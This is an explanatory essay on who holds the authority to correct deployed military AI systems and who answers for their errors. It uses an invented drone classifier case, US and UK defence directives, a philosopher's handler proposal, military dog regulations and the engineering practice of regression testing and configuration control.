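# Who may correct a deployed AI system, and who answers for its errors: operators, engineers and commanders

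## What correcting an AI system involves, and who takes part

Correcting an AI system means changing it, or changing the limits on its use, because it has made an error. The change can be as small as a new setting or as large as retraining the whole model. In armed forces, several people share this work, and the person who answers for an error often does not decide what happens to the system afterwards.

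Suppose an army unit watches a farming district with a drone. A classifier, software that sorts each vehicle into a category, marks the ones that look like weapons, and a sergeant decides whether to act on each mark. At harvest time the classifier starts marking farm trucks loaded with irrigation pipe as missile launchers. The sergeant reports the fault twice, but the false marks continue. One evening she accepts a mark that looks convincing, and a strike destroys a truck and kills its driver. She has to explain her decision to an inquiry, but a distant office decides whether to retrain the classifier. That office maintains the same software for forty units, and the other thirty-nine have not reported the fault.

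### The parties

The sergeant is the operator. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs autonomous functions in American weapons, defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system. The sergeant knows what the district's trucks look like, how the evening light falls and which marks turned out to be wrong, but she seldom knows what pictures the model was trained on or how it scored in tests. She can decline to act on a mark, switch a function off and write a report.

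Her commander holds legal authority over the unit and its use of force. The commander knows the mission, the rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may use force) and any other intelligence received. The commander can forbid the unit to use the classifier, or allow it only by day, but normally has neither the skill nor the permission to alter the software.

The distant office is the engineering authority, which approves technical changes and certifies the system as fit for use. It has the test results, the list of versions in service and the fault reports from every unit, but it cannot see conditions in this district. The developer, the company or agency that built the model, has the training data, the code and the people who can change them, but it too knows little about pipe trucks until someone sends it pictures.

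*Principles into Practice*, a work on AI and military ethics, divides people differently, into creators, operators and executors. Creators include maintenance staff, procurement managers and owners of intellectual property as well as programmers. Executors make decisions informed by the system and may also be its operators. In the truck case, the sergeant is both. If a targeting officer had made the decision from her screen, the person with the closest view of the errors would not have been the person answering for the strike.

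In *Losing the Loop* (2026), an essay for the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano write that designers now build a system, commanders authorise its use and operators monitor it. They expect that as systems do more for themselves, human influence will shift to the earlier stages of design, programming and authorisation, and it will become harder to attribute an outcome to anyone in particular. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive that binds the ministry's staff, states that the behaviour of an AI-enabled system is not solely the operator's responsibility. It requires those who govern a system to name a responsible person for each contributing factor, such as the correctness of the training data.

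### Kinds of correction

Someone first has to find out why the system made a wrong mark, because the same wrong mark can have several causes. The training pictures may have included no loaded farm trucks. The unit may have fitted a new camera whose images differ from the ones the model learned from. Or the software may be set to raise a mark on weak evidence. The corrections below run roughly from the easiest to those that change the system most.

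An operating restriction limits how a system is used without changing anything inside it. The commander might order the unit to ignore launcher marks in the farming district until the harvest is over, or to act on them only when a second source confirms them. The UK Ministry of Defence requires limits on a system's behaviour, which may be geographical, temporal or functional. The model does not need to be tested again, but someone needs to check that the restriction covers the conditions in which the error occurs, and that the unit can still find real launchers without the marks.

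Changing a threshold alters one number. Most classifiers give each image a score for each category, say between 0 and 1, and the software marks the image when the score reaches a set level. Suppose that 1,000 vehicles pass in a month and 10 of them are launchers. With the threshold at 0.6, the system marks 9 launchers and 50 trucks, so about 15% of its marks are right. At 0.8, it marks 7 launchers and 10 trucks, and about 41% are right. The sergeant now has far fewer false alarms, but the unit misses three launchers instead of one. These figures are invented, but raising a threshold generally has this effect. Testers therefore have to measure both kinds of error again, on the same images, and someone has to decide what trade-off between them is acceptable.

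In a system built on a language model, the nearest equivalent is the prompt, the written instructions the model receives with each task. Rewriting the prompt does not change the model's learned parameters, but the effects are harder to confine, because a sentence added to fix one kind of answer may alter others. So testers need a broad sample of ordinary tasks as well as the ones that went wrong. The British directive has no separate rule for thresholds or prompts. Both fall under its general requirement that, where people intend to modify an AI system, procedures must assure that its behaviour stays acceptable.

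Some systems also compare what they sense with reference data, such as a library of radar signatures or vehicle outlines. A technician could add the pipe truck to the library, again without changing the learned parameters. The tests must show that the new entry matches pipe trucks but not launchers with a similar outline. The UK Ministry of Defence requires configuration management for all data that influences a system's output, with controls equivalent to those on the AI itself, so a new library entry creates a new version and needs a record. Engineers call changes to code, settings or reference data "reprogramming", whether or not they also involve training.

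Fine-tuning is the first correction on this scale that changes what the model has learned. The developer starts from the existing parameters and trains the model on a small set of new examples, perhaps two thousand labelled pictures of pipe trucks. For each batch of pictures, the training program compares the model's answers with the labels and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Because the model uses the same parameters for every category, an adjustment that teaches it about pipe trucks can spoil its recognition of fuel tankers, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. The British directive therefore requires tests of both existing and new behaviours after any such update, including regression testing, in which testers rerun the old tests to see whether anything has got worse.

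Full retraining goes further, because the developer amends the whole training dataset and trains a model on it from the start. Every parameter may change, and the new model may fail where the old one worked. Little of the evidence about the old model therefore applies to the new one. The UK Ministry of Defence requires separate datasets for training, for the developers' own tests and for verification by a separate team.

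The US Department of Defense likewise requires appropriate testing of any change made after a weapon's initial operational tests, to make sure that critical safety features have not degraded. Some autonomous weapons also need a new review by senior officials if their algorithms have changed so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. The truck classifier would not need that review, because the sergeant selects the targets and the weapon would therefore count as semi-autonomous under the directive. The testing rules would still apply.

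Withdrawal takes the system out of use. It is technically the simplest step, but it comes last here because the unit loses the whole capability. The British directive requires withdrawal when an operational system behaves outside acceptable bounds, until a review at the appropriate level. Soldiers who have relied on the classifier for a year may no longer be able to pick out a launcher by eye, so this fallback should be tested while the system is out of use.

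The requirements given here are from the 2023 text of the American directive and may change. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a White House memorandum that instructed the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

### The separate powers

Control authority is the recognised power to stop, restrict or change a system. In practice, different people can hold different parts of that power, and there are also weaker rights to report, to ask and to be heard.

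- Stopping use. The sergeant can disregard a mark or switch the function off. The US Department of Defense requires clear procedures by which trained operators can activate and deactivate system functions. Stopping also comes in sizes: one strike, one unit's classifier, or all forty.
- Reporting an error. She sends in the picture, the mark and what the vehicle turned out to be. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a defence bill that a Senate committee approved in June 2026 would set up a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would also require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, which would give the recipient of a report something to investigate.
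- Requesting a change. A request asks for action, and the recipient may refuse. Under the American directive the heads of the major commands pass operational needs upwards through the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.
- Being consulted. The decision-maker must hear the operator before deciding, and can then decide otherwise. The UK Ministry of Defence requires projects to involve users in testing after a system's retraining, though its "users" include maintainers, support staff and people whom the system affects.
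- Vetoing a change. For autonomous weapons that need senior review, three American officials must all approve before fielding, so any one of them can block it unless the Deputy Secretary of Defense waives the requirement for urgent military need.
- Ordering a change. Whoever holds this power can direct the developer to work on pipe trucks ahead of its other tasks, and usually has to find the money.
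- Building a change. This takes data, code and skilled people. The British directive advises officials to settle access to data and algorithms, and ownership of them, in the contract with the supplier. A ministry that neglects this may be entitled to order a correction and have no means of making one.
- Releasing a change. The engineering authority certifies that a tested version is fit for use. Configuration control, the practice of allowing only recorded, tested and approved versions into service, depends on somebody holding this power and on everybody else respecting it.
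- Installing a change. A released version still has to reach the unit's equipment at some particular hour. A commander in the middle of an operation may prefer a fault that the troops know to a new version that they do not.

Rules can specify how to correct an AI system without settling who decides to do it. A US Department of Defense directive, for example, requires officials to verify, before fielding an autonomous weapon that needs senior review, that tests have shown engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The directive does not say who decides that a behaviour calls for reprogramming, or give the operator who saw it a part in that decision.

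Wood (2026) proposes in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that the people who work with such systems and answer for them should have "some broad say" in retraining and reprogramming. A say can mean any of the powers above. If it means consultation, the sergeant would see the proposed fix and comment on it, and the distant office would still decide. If it means a veto, she could keep the old version in service, perhaps for thirty-nine units that have never seen a pipe truck. The power to order a change would let her set the developer's priorities, and the power to install one would let her alter her own unit's system tonight. Someone who accepts consultation may still think it reckless to let her install changes. Much of the disagreement over who should correct AI systems depends on which power each side has in mind, and people often argue about "control" or "involvement" without specifying which they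 mean.

### Accountability, moral responsibility and liability

Answering for an error can also mean more than one thing. Schraagen's collection *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* (2024) has separate chapters on accountability, moral responsibility and liability, and the truck case shows why they need separating.

Accountability is the duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. The sergeant is accountable to the inquiry because she must explain why she accepted the mark after reporting the fault twice, and the inquiry may discipline her. She is accountable even if the inquiry finds that she acted reasonably, because the duty to explain comes before the verdict.

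A person is morally responsible for an outcome if they deserve blame or praise for it. If an engineer at the developer knew the training pictures contained no loaded farm trucks and kept quiet to meet a deadline, that engineer would deserve some blame for the driver's death, even if no inquiry ever identified them. People disagree about whether someone deserves blame for every harm of this kind. Philosophers call a harm for which no one deserves blame a responsibility gap.

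Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or suffer punishment. The state is liable if the law requires it to compensate the driver's family, which the law may do even when every individual involved took reasonable care.

The UK Ministry of Defence requires an analysis of how people and AI divide their tasks, partly to ensure that there is "no accountability gap", meaning that humans remain accountable for the system's effects and in control of them. The wording does not require the same person to be both accountable and in control. The truck case could meet this requirement, with the sergeant accountable for the strike and the distant office in control of the classifier.

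## The case for giving operators a say

Wood, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues that someone in the sergeant's position should take part in the distant office's decision. The argument appears in a July 2026 paper that is mostly about trust and how soldiers and doctors can work responsibly with AI systems whose reasoning nobody can follow. Wood makes the claim about correction in one sentence, but it rests on the paper's earlier account of human-machine teams.

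### A handler instead of a user

Wood writes about opaque systems, whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings they cannot follow. Such a system will sometimes surprise the people who work with it, no matter how many tests it has passed. Some engineers have responded by adding software that explains each output. Wood thinks this can help, but people will use an explanation only if they already trust it, and a system that gives wrong explanations may lose more trust than one that gives none. Besides, people trust each other without seeing into each other's minds.

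A working dog is opaque too. Its body limits what it can do, as hardware limits an AI system, and its training shapes how it does a task. When told to fetch, a hunting retriever runs off at once, while a guide dog first makes sure that its owner is safe. The handler cannot explain each choice the dog makes, but learns to sense when it is likely to misbehave. For a handler, Wood writes, "the key is not transparency, but rather familiarity". Wood points out that owners often trust their pets more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows far more about why animals act as they do. Pilots and tank commanders develop a similar familiarity with their machines.

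Someone who thinks of themselves as a user expects a tool to do its job, whereas a dog handler expects some disobedience, watches for it and decides when to let the dog off the leash. Wood argues that people should treat AI systems as partners that may go wrong, because using an unpredictable system like a hammer is risky. This argument does not claim that AI systems are agents. Wood also assumes that any system in service is predictable enough to meet the laws of war, and no handler should use one that is not.

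### From training to repair

Wood models the handler on the soldier who works with a combat assault dog. The handler's role is more demanding than the sergeant's, because a handler works with one system from its training onwards, whereas the sergeant received her classifier ready-made.

During training, handlers learn what data the system is learning from, what mistakes it makes and how its trainers deal with them. They should also try to trick or break it. A handler in the farming district might have spent a week testing the classifier on pictures of farm machinery and found, months before the harvest, that it misclassifies long pipes on a flatbed. Wood compares buying a finished AI system to buying a trained dog, which will not simply obey its new owner.

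In deployment, officers give handlers their tasks, and handlers judge whether they can lawfully use the system to carry them out. Handlers halt the strike if the danger to civilians is too great. They are also responsible for what the system does. Wood argues that a dog's handler answers for its mistakes because allowing for those mistakes is a central part of deciding when to take off the muzzle. This is meant to close the responsibility gap by ensuring that an identifiable person always answers for what the system does.

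Wood wants handlers to stay with the system after a mission while technicians look for faults and repair them. Handlers can help technicians find problems faster, and they also need to know what went wrong and what the technicians are doing about it. Wood finds "reasonable grounds to include handlers in any decisions" about retraining or reprogramming a system whose mistakes in the field have had unwanted results. Because handlers are "the ones who are expected to carry responsibility for mistakes", Wood argues that respect for their relationship with the system implies "some broad say over what happens when things go awry".

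"Reasonable grounds" is a cautious phrase, but "any decisions" would cover everything from a new threshold to a full retraining. Wood does not explain what a broad say includes.

### The argument in steps

Wood does not set the argument out formally, but it can be rebuilt like this:

1. Nobody can fully explain or predict what an opaque AI system will do.
2. Someone who is familiar with such a system can still use it responsibly, as a handler does with a dog.
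3. Armed forces should therefore pair opaque systems with handlers, who stay with them from training to repair.
4. Handlers carry responsibility for the mistakes their systems make in use.
5. Fairness: people who carry responsibility for a system's mistakes should have some influence over its correction.
6. Knowledge: handlers know things about how the system fails that technicians need.
7. Trust: when handlers take part in repairs, they trust the system more and the team works better.
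8. So handlers should have a say in retraining and reprogramming after errors.

Fairness, knowledge and trust are independent reasons for giving handlers a say, but they support different powers. In Wood's text, only fairness directly supports a say. Knowledge is a reason for handlers to be present at repairs, and trust is mainly a reason to keep them informed.

It seems unfair to blame someone for a fault she had no power to correct. But giving the sergeant a say in retraining after the strike cannot make the blame for that strike any fairer. She lacked influence before the strike, when her two reports changed nothing. Fairness therefore supports giving her a right to report errors and request changes, and requiring the office to reply. It also supports consulting her about the fix, because she will have to answer for what she does with the new version, and letting her refuse to use a version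 she distrusts. The sergeants of the other thirty-nine units answer for their own strikes, so fairness does not entitle her to veto what they use, and certainly not to build or release software.

An army could also deal with the unfairness by relieving the sergeant of blame for the fault. The inquiry might decide that responsibility for it passed to the office that received her report. She would still have to explain why she accepted that evening's mark, but she would not answer for the classifier's confusion of pipes with missiles. This might well be easier than involving forty sergeants in software decisions, and the principle that blame and influence should go together gives no reason to prefer one remedy over the other.

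Wood has a reason to resist this. If the handler does not answer for the error, someone else must, or the responsibility gap returns. Wood also expects fewer bad strikes when particular people know it is their job to prevent them. That is a good reason to hold handlers responsible for deciding to use a system, but a weaker reason to hold them responsible for what is inside it. In the muzzle example, the handler is responsible for releasing the dog, and the matching power is the power not to release it. A handler who can halt a strike already has that power. Fairness requires more only where handlers have a formal power to stop that they can seldom use in practice, for instance because the commander insists on using the system or there is no time to doubt it.

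A handler may notice that the false marks come in low evening light, or only when the pipes overhang the tailgate. A technician with only a log of scores could take weeks to work that out. This is a strong reason to collect handlers' reports, involve them in the diagnosis, and consult them about which pictures to add and which conditions to test, but it is a poor reason to give them a veto. The sergeant cannot know from her experience of pipe trucks whether retraining will make the model worse at recognising fuel tankers.

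Wood concedes that familiarity can produce trust without producing accurate predictions, and that handlers also need some technical knowledge. On Wood's reading of the research, pet owners can tell when something is "off" with an animal but are not always good at predicting what it will do. Noticing a problem is enough to justify a report, but choosing the right correction requires more than that. Experiments have tested how well users do it.

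Retraining also makes some of this knowledge out of date, because the handler has a feel for the old model and the new one may fail in other places. That is a reason to involve handlers in the retraining, so that they get to know the new model as it is trained. But when someone has to decide whether to adopt the new version, the handler may know it little better than anyone else.

Handlers may lose trust in a system if technicians change it without explanation, because they have to guess how much of its old behaviour remains. Wood expects that taking part in repairs will build a lasting camaraderie. These points support telling handlers what has changed and letting them practise with the new version before they rely on it. They may also support giving handlers a say in when their unit installs it. Much of this requires only a good explanation, not influence over the decision.

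Close bonds with machines may even get in the way of correcting them. Wood repeats two stories from a 2009 news report. One bomb-disposal soldier brought a robot in for repair with tears in his eyes and asked the workshop to put "Scooby-Doo" back together. Another ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a disabled robot. Wood worries that soldiers will risk their lives for replaceable machines, and suggests pairing each handler with a program that armed forces can load into one vehicle after another, so that the handler can treat the vehicle as expendable. But the handler's bond would then be with the software, which is what retraining changes, and the handler might excuse its errors or resist a correction it needs. Wood does not consider whether attachment could hinder correction.

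### What the rules for real dogs provide

Wood says handlers accompany their dogs through almost every phase of a deployment. American regulations show how much handlers get to decide.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Military Working Dog (MWD) Program* (2011), a directive last amended in 2020, makes the Secretary of the Air Force responsible for the training, use and final disposition of dogs across the armed forces. The Department of the Air Force's *DoD Military Working Dog (MWD) Program* (2024), a joint instruction, puts the directive into practice for every service. Its main text dates from 2019, with later amendments. In its *Evaluation of the DoD Military Working Dog Program's Management of Canine Welfare* (2026), the DoD Office of Inspector General measured the programme against the instruction's April 2025 version. The services also have their own rules. The U.S. Army's *Canine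 Holistic Health and Fitness* (2025) lists a separate Army regulation, and the Department of the Air Force's *Military Working Dog Program* (2022) governs the daily work of Air Force and Space Force dog teams. The table combines the joint instruction with these Air Force rules.

| Decision | Who decides | The handler's part |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dog to bite | The handler, within the rules on force and the commander's orders | Makes sure the dog has identified the target, gives a warning if there is time, and calls the dog off if the person surrenders |
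| Retraining | The kennel master, who runs the unit's dog programme for its commander | Carries out the monthly training plan and records the dog's work |
| Certifying a detector dog | The kennel master or a trainer tests the team, and the installation commander normally certifies it | Takes the test with the dog |
| Retirement | A review board at the 341st Training Squadron, after the unit commander applies | Keeps the daily records that go into the file when performance is the problem |
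| Adoption after retirement | The unit commander | Has first preference if that is best for the dog |

Handlers have real authority over the dog in the field, but other people make the formal decisions about correcting it. Some of these decisions leave little room for opinion. An explosives dog must score at least 95% in its formal tests. If it falls short, or drops below 50% on any one odour in a month's training, dog and handler must complete at least 15 days of remedial training. If a dog fails a critical task in controlled aggression, such as letting go on command, the squadron commander must forbid in writing its release against people until it has retrained and passed a new test. Units need the programme manager's written approval to train a dog on an unlisted odour, which is close to configuration control.

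The Air Force also has a reason not to let handlers judge their own cases. When retraining fails, the unit has to find out whether the dog or the handler is at fault. A kennel master who works a dog personally must have a trainer test the pair. Operators of AI systems have the same conflict of interest. The sergeant may be right that the classifier is bad at classifying farm trucks, but her unit may also have been flying the drone too high, and she is not the best person to rule that out.

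Other parts of the regulations favour Wood. A handler should normally have only one dog. The Department of the Air Force warns that moving a dog quickly to another handler significantly reduces its performance, and a detector dog has to repeat its certification demonstration when its handler changes. Familiarity evidently matters enough that the certificate belongs to the dog and handler together. Handlers also have something like a right to be consulted in one situation. If a suspicious object in a combat zone needs examining and no bomb-disposal team is available, the squadron commander should get a recommendation from the kennel master or the handler before deciding whether to search.

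The kennel master's background may be the most useful detail for the AI case. Kennel masters must complete a trainers' course that admits only people with at least 18 months' experience as handlers. The person who orders a dog's retraining has therefore done the handler's job, and works in the same unit as the dog. The distant office in the truck case has neither advantage. An army could gain the first by posting former operators to its engineering authority, or the second by placing some of that authority's staff with the units, without giving current operators a vote.

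The regulations fit Wood's account of training less well. Wood says that handlers of combat assault dogs work with them throughout their training. In the general programme, the 341st Training Squadron in Texas buys the dogs, trains them and ships them to their units, so a handler may first meet a dog after its basic training. Wood could fairly answer that these are not the dogs he describes. "Combat assault dog" is a special operations term, and the joint instruction does not list it as a type of dog. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General, US Special Operations Command has a waiver and does not get its dogs from the Texas squadron. Its handlers may have more influence than the general rules suggest. But the ordinary regulations show that an armed force can take the bond between handler and dog very seriously and still give the decision on retraining to someone else.

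### One model, many handlers

Retraining a dog changes only that dog, but Wood recognises that a failure in one networked AI system may spread to many platforms. Wood concludes that such systems need even closer ties to their handlers than dogs do. That makes sense for decisions in the field, where a person close to each platform can stop it. But the paper does not discuss what happens when, for example, forty units share one model. The model then has forty handlers, and a change that suits one of them also reaches the others and may make it work worse for them.

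Wood also notes that a dog's mistake usually arises from a particular moment, such as a fright, while an AI system's mistake may reveal a fault that every copy shares. One handler's report can therefore be valuable to all forty units, but that handler's preferred remedy deserves less weight because thirty-nine other people have to live with it.

One reply is to limit each handler's say to local corrections. The sergeant could restrict the classifier's use in her district or raise its threshold there, while the office kept control of the shared parameters. This fits the knowledge argument well, since she knows local conditions best. But it works only when a local setting can solve the problem, and raising the threshold does not enable the model to distinguish a pipe from a missile.

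Another option is to give each handler a separate copy to train, which would make the arrangement more like the one for dogs. The engineering authority would then have to test forty diverging versions, and each unit might have to discover the pipe truck problem for itself.

A collective say looks more promising. Handlers could choose representatives to sit on the body that decides on changes to the shared model. The dog programme already has a joint committee on policy, training and doctrine. Each service's programme manager has an equal vote on it, but handlers have no seats of their own. Representation would bring forty people's knowledge into one decision. It would do less for fairness, because the other handlers may outvote the sergeant and she will still have to answer for her own unit's next strike.

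### When handler, engineer and commander disagree

Suppose the sergeant wants the classifier out of service until it has been retrained. The engineer says retraining and testing will take six weeks, and the commander needs warning of launchers tomorrow. All three have heard one another out. Wood's paper offers no rule for deciding between them. It puts handlers in charge of their machines and allows them to halt a strike that would break the laws of war, even if an officer has ordered it. On retraining, it says only that handlers should have a broad say, which the sergeant could have had whatever is decided.

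Wood's paper describes the handler approach as a sketch and leaves the institutional problems to later work with policy-makers and military professionals. That is reasonable, since a philosopher can show that excluding handlers is wrong without drafting the procedure for including them. But until someone specifies what a broad say requires, an office could claim to have given handlers one by sending them a feedback form.

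The dog regulations suggest that it is better to divide the decisions among people than to rank the people. The handler decides whether to release the dog, and the commander can forbid it. The kennel master orders retraining, and the review board decides on retirement. Similarly, the engineer could decide whether a new version is fit for release, the commander whether the unit can do without the classifier for six weeks, and the sergeant whether to act on a particular mark.

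The commander may still order her to keep working with a classifier she believes is unfit. Rules can settle some of these conflicts in advance. The Department of the Air Force, for instance, forbids commanders to send a dog team directly to a suspicious package, except in combat when no bomb-disposal team is available. An equivalent rule for the classifier might forbid anyone to order a strike based on its marks alone in a farming district at harvest time.

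If the sergeant is entitled to influence because she is responsible, as Wood's fairness premise holds, then a commander who overrules her in a conflict that no rule foresaw should take over responsibility for the fault she warned about. The paper does not draw this conclusion. This transfer of responsibility would require a written record of her objection, made before the strike.

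## The case for leaving corrections to engineers

Engineers can have good reasons to refuse a change the sergeant wants. Most of those reasons concern places she never sees and errors that don't appear on her screen. A written objection may protect her if the commander overrules her, but it doesn't show that the engineers should make the change.

### One site's fix

In an example with invented figures, forty sites share one model, which marks possible threats. The sergeant's site has 30 false alarms a month because of the pipe trucks, and the other 39 have about 10 each. Every site also misses about 2 real threats a month. At the sergeant's request, the developer retrains the model on pictures of pipe trucks, and false alarms at her site fall to 10. But the model now gives lower scores to anything long and tubular, and misses rise from 2 to 3 at each of the other 39 sites. Everything else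 stays the same.

| Monthly errors (invented figures) | Before | After | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms at the sergeant's site | 30 | 10 | 20 fewer |
| Missed threats at each of the other 39 sites | 2 | 3 | 39 more |

The sergeant would be delighted with the new version, but across the whole army it means 20 fewer false alarms and 39 more missed threats every month. That is worthwhile only if a false alarm does at least about twice as much harm as a miss, which it may. Most false alarms end with an operator taking a second look, but one killed a driver. A missed launcher may do nothing that month, or it may hit a barracks. Someone has to weigh these harms, and the sergeant's records cover only the drop in false alarms.

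The other sites would probably not notice the extra misses either. If misses happen independently at an average of 2 a month, a site will have 3 or more in about one month in three by chance, so a sergeant who counts 3 has no reason to suspect the new version. An office that adds up the misses from all 39 sites would expect about 78 a month, give or take 9, so a total of 117 would clearly stand out.

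Operators' evidence is lopsided as well as thin. The sergeant learns of a false alarm whenever she checks a mark and sees a truck, but she learns of a miss only if the launcher fires or another source reports it. Her reports will therefore overstate false alarms relative to misses, and retraining on such reports alone would push the model towards marking fewer and fewer vehicles. This is an inference from how operators learn of errors, not an experimental finding. An office could reduce the problem by asking units to check a random sample of unmarked vehicles, but that remedy supports the engineers' case, because the office would have to design the sample.

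### Test results apply to one version

A test result describes the version tested. If the office measures how often version 12 misses launchers and the developer then retrains the model, that figure is weak evidence of how often version 13 will miss them. With ordinary software, engineers can sometimes show that a change to one part cannot affect another, and rerun only some of the tests. They can rarely show this for a neural network, the kind of model behind most image classifiers, because its categories share parameters.

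So they rely on regression testing. The office keeps a collection of images with known answers, including launchers from all 40 sites, fuel tankers, decoys and every vehicle that has caused errors before. It runs the old and new versions on the same images and compares the results by category and by site, because the average can improve while one category gets much worse. In the example, this would reveal the extra misses before release if the collection held enough launchers from the other 39 sites. Once the developer has fixed the pipe truck fault, the office adds pipe trucks to the collection so that any later version with the same fault will fail the test.

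Regression testing depends on configuration control. Each version gets a number and a record of its training data, settings and test results, the person who approved it and the units that have it. Anyone who wants a change submits a request. The office works out what else the change might affect, has the developer build it, tests the result and releases or rejects it. Units keep the previous version so they can go back to it.

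Leaving corrections to engineers also protects a sergeant who has to explain a strike on a truck, though it may look like bureaucracy to her. Investigators need to know which version of the model marked the truck and to run that version again on the same picture. If her unit had quietly altered its own copy, nobody could establish whether the developer's model or the unit's alteration had caused the mark.

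The Pentagon already asks for similar records in software development. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that an instruction in force since 8 September requires teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. Before deployment, teams must also confirm that each AI-enabled capability meets its performance benchmarks, and they must keep monitoring its performance against them once it is in use.

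### Forty versions instead of one

If each site had its own version, the sergeant could have her fix without causing misses elsewhere, but the testers would have much more work. To show with 95% confidence that a model makes some dangerous error in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases, they need about 3,000 representative cases without one such error. They do this once for a shared model, but forty separate models would require about 120,000 cases, because error-free results for the version used in the mountains are weak evidence about the version used on farmland.

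They would also have to repeat much of that work whenever a change affected everybody. If the enemy started hiding launchers under a new kind of netting, the developer would have to retrain forty models, and the office would have to test and release them all. A unit that moved to another district would need a different version, and its soldiers would have to get used to that version's mistakes.

As a compromise, the office could group the sites by terrain and maintain four versions, which would cut the 120,000 cases to 12,000. Or it could keep one model, test it at thresholds from, say, 0.6 to 0.8, and let each site choose a setting within that range. Operators could then change their own system without creating an untested version. The sergeant could reduce her false alarms this way while she waited for a version that the office could safely give to everyone.

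### What the American directive requires

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, puts much of this reasoning into rules. Before a system is fielded, testers must try it under realistic conditions against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures, and must look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. If the system uses AI, they must also confirm that its algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data".

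A system can need new tests when its surroundings change, even if its software stays the same. The service that owns the weapon must arrange monitoring to catch changes in the system's design or operating environment that require more testing. A harvest that fills the roads with pipe trucks is one such change. Under this rule, the sergeant's two reports should have been useful evidence.

The rules on retesting fit older kinds of software better than retrained models. Testers must look for new "operating states", which for a weapon might include searching, tracking or firing. Each new or revised state needs its own tests, and a change in how the system can move between states may require repeating the operational tests on the whole system. A retrained classifier may have the same states as before and still mark the wrong vehicles. In that case, only the general rule that a change must not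 degrade critical safety features applies, and the directive's glossary does not define those features.

The forty-site retraining shows why the missing definition matters. Under the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements (strikes on people or objects that nobody meant to attack) to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives. A missed launcher is not an unintended engagement, so a tester who read "critical safety features" narrowly could pass the new version because it strikes fewer trucks, and leave the 39 extra misses to someone who measures mission performance. A careful tester would report both kinds of error, but the directive does not specify how many missed launchers are as bad as one unintended strike.

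The US Department of Defense's 2023 text also leaves testers more discretion than the 2012 version, which required "a regression test of the software" after any change following the initial operational tests. The current version calls for the department's best available methods and leaves several decisions about further tests to the Pentagon's director of operational testing. This may be sensible, because a regression test designed for conventional code can miss the effects of retraining. But it also allows an office to comply without running the comparison that would have caught the extra misses.

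### Retraining and senior review

Some autonomous weapons need senior review before development and again before fielding. The old directive did not say whether retraining a weapon required a new review. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, raised the problem in CSIS's 2022 *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. Allen warned that requiring a new review for every retraining might make an already formidable process impossible to complete. Performance could also suffer if developers could not retrain quickly when conditions changed.

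Allen proposed that senior officials approve the method for updating a weapon when they approve the weapon itself. They would examine how the developer produces new training data and how testers decide that an update is reliable, and list which new features would require another review. Updates that followed the approved method could then go ahead without their approval. Allen compared this to the regulation of software updates in cars.

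The 2023 revision only partly settled the question. A modified weapon now needs a new senior review only if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from the approved ones. Routine retraining can therefore go ahead without a new review, which removes Allen's main worry. But the text mentions reprogramming, not retraining, and does not define a substantial difference. Before fielding, officials must verify that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly and that someone will monitor changes in data inputs. The text does not require them to approve a standing method for producing training data and judging updates, which was the core of the CSIS proposal.

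Someone has to decide whether a particular retraining makes a substantial difference. The services submit the weapons that need review, so the organisation making the change is also the first to judge whether the change needs permission. It can ask for advice from a working group, which has representatives from policy, acquisition, research, testing, legal and AI offices and from the Joint Staff, but none representing operators.

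It is hard to know how well this works in practice. In 2022, Allen wrote that no part of the department had tried to take a weapon through senior review. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described the department as largely unforthcoming about how it applies the directive.

### The revision ordered in 2026

These rules may not last much longer. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The deadline was 3 September, but no new text had been publicly reported by 2 December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued the update without announcing it. Until a new text is public, outsiders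 cannot tell what it changes about retraining.

The memorandum's policies could push the revision towards strict engineering authority or away from it. The memorandum calls for rigorous testing, and it tells agencies to make sure that no company can materially modify a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. But it also tells officials to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and they could easily see a six-week regression test as one. A week later, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the Secretary of Defense to ask what would reduce the risks if the revision compressed testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement over the use of force (Gallego, 2026).

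The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed", but does not specify who should have this ability. A new directive that repeated the definition would leave the roles of the sergeant and the office unchanged.

### Santoro's argument for control by design

Engineers can measure the exchange of 20 false alarms for 39 misses, but their measurements do not show whether to accept it. Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, addressed that choice in a July 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. He argues that the balance between missed threats and wrongful strikes should be set in design and doctrine, and that operators should not try to reset it under fire.

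Santoro imagines troops whose intelligence links a threat to a white van. When a white van appears, its colour means little by itself, so the troops look at how it moves, when it arrived and what it is near. Santoro argues that if these cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, designers can in principle build them into a model, contrary to the usual conclusion that such judgements must stay with humans on the spot. Without regular cues, the soldier is relying on intuition, probably while tired and under stress, which is a poor basis for killing someone. Even if every battle is new, a situation too strange for a model trained on extensive data will probably defeat a frightened human as well.

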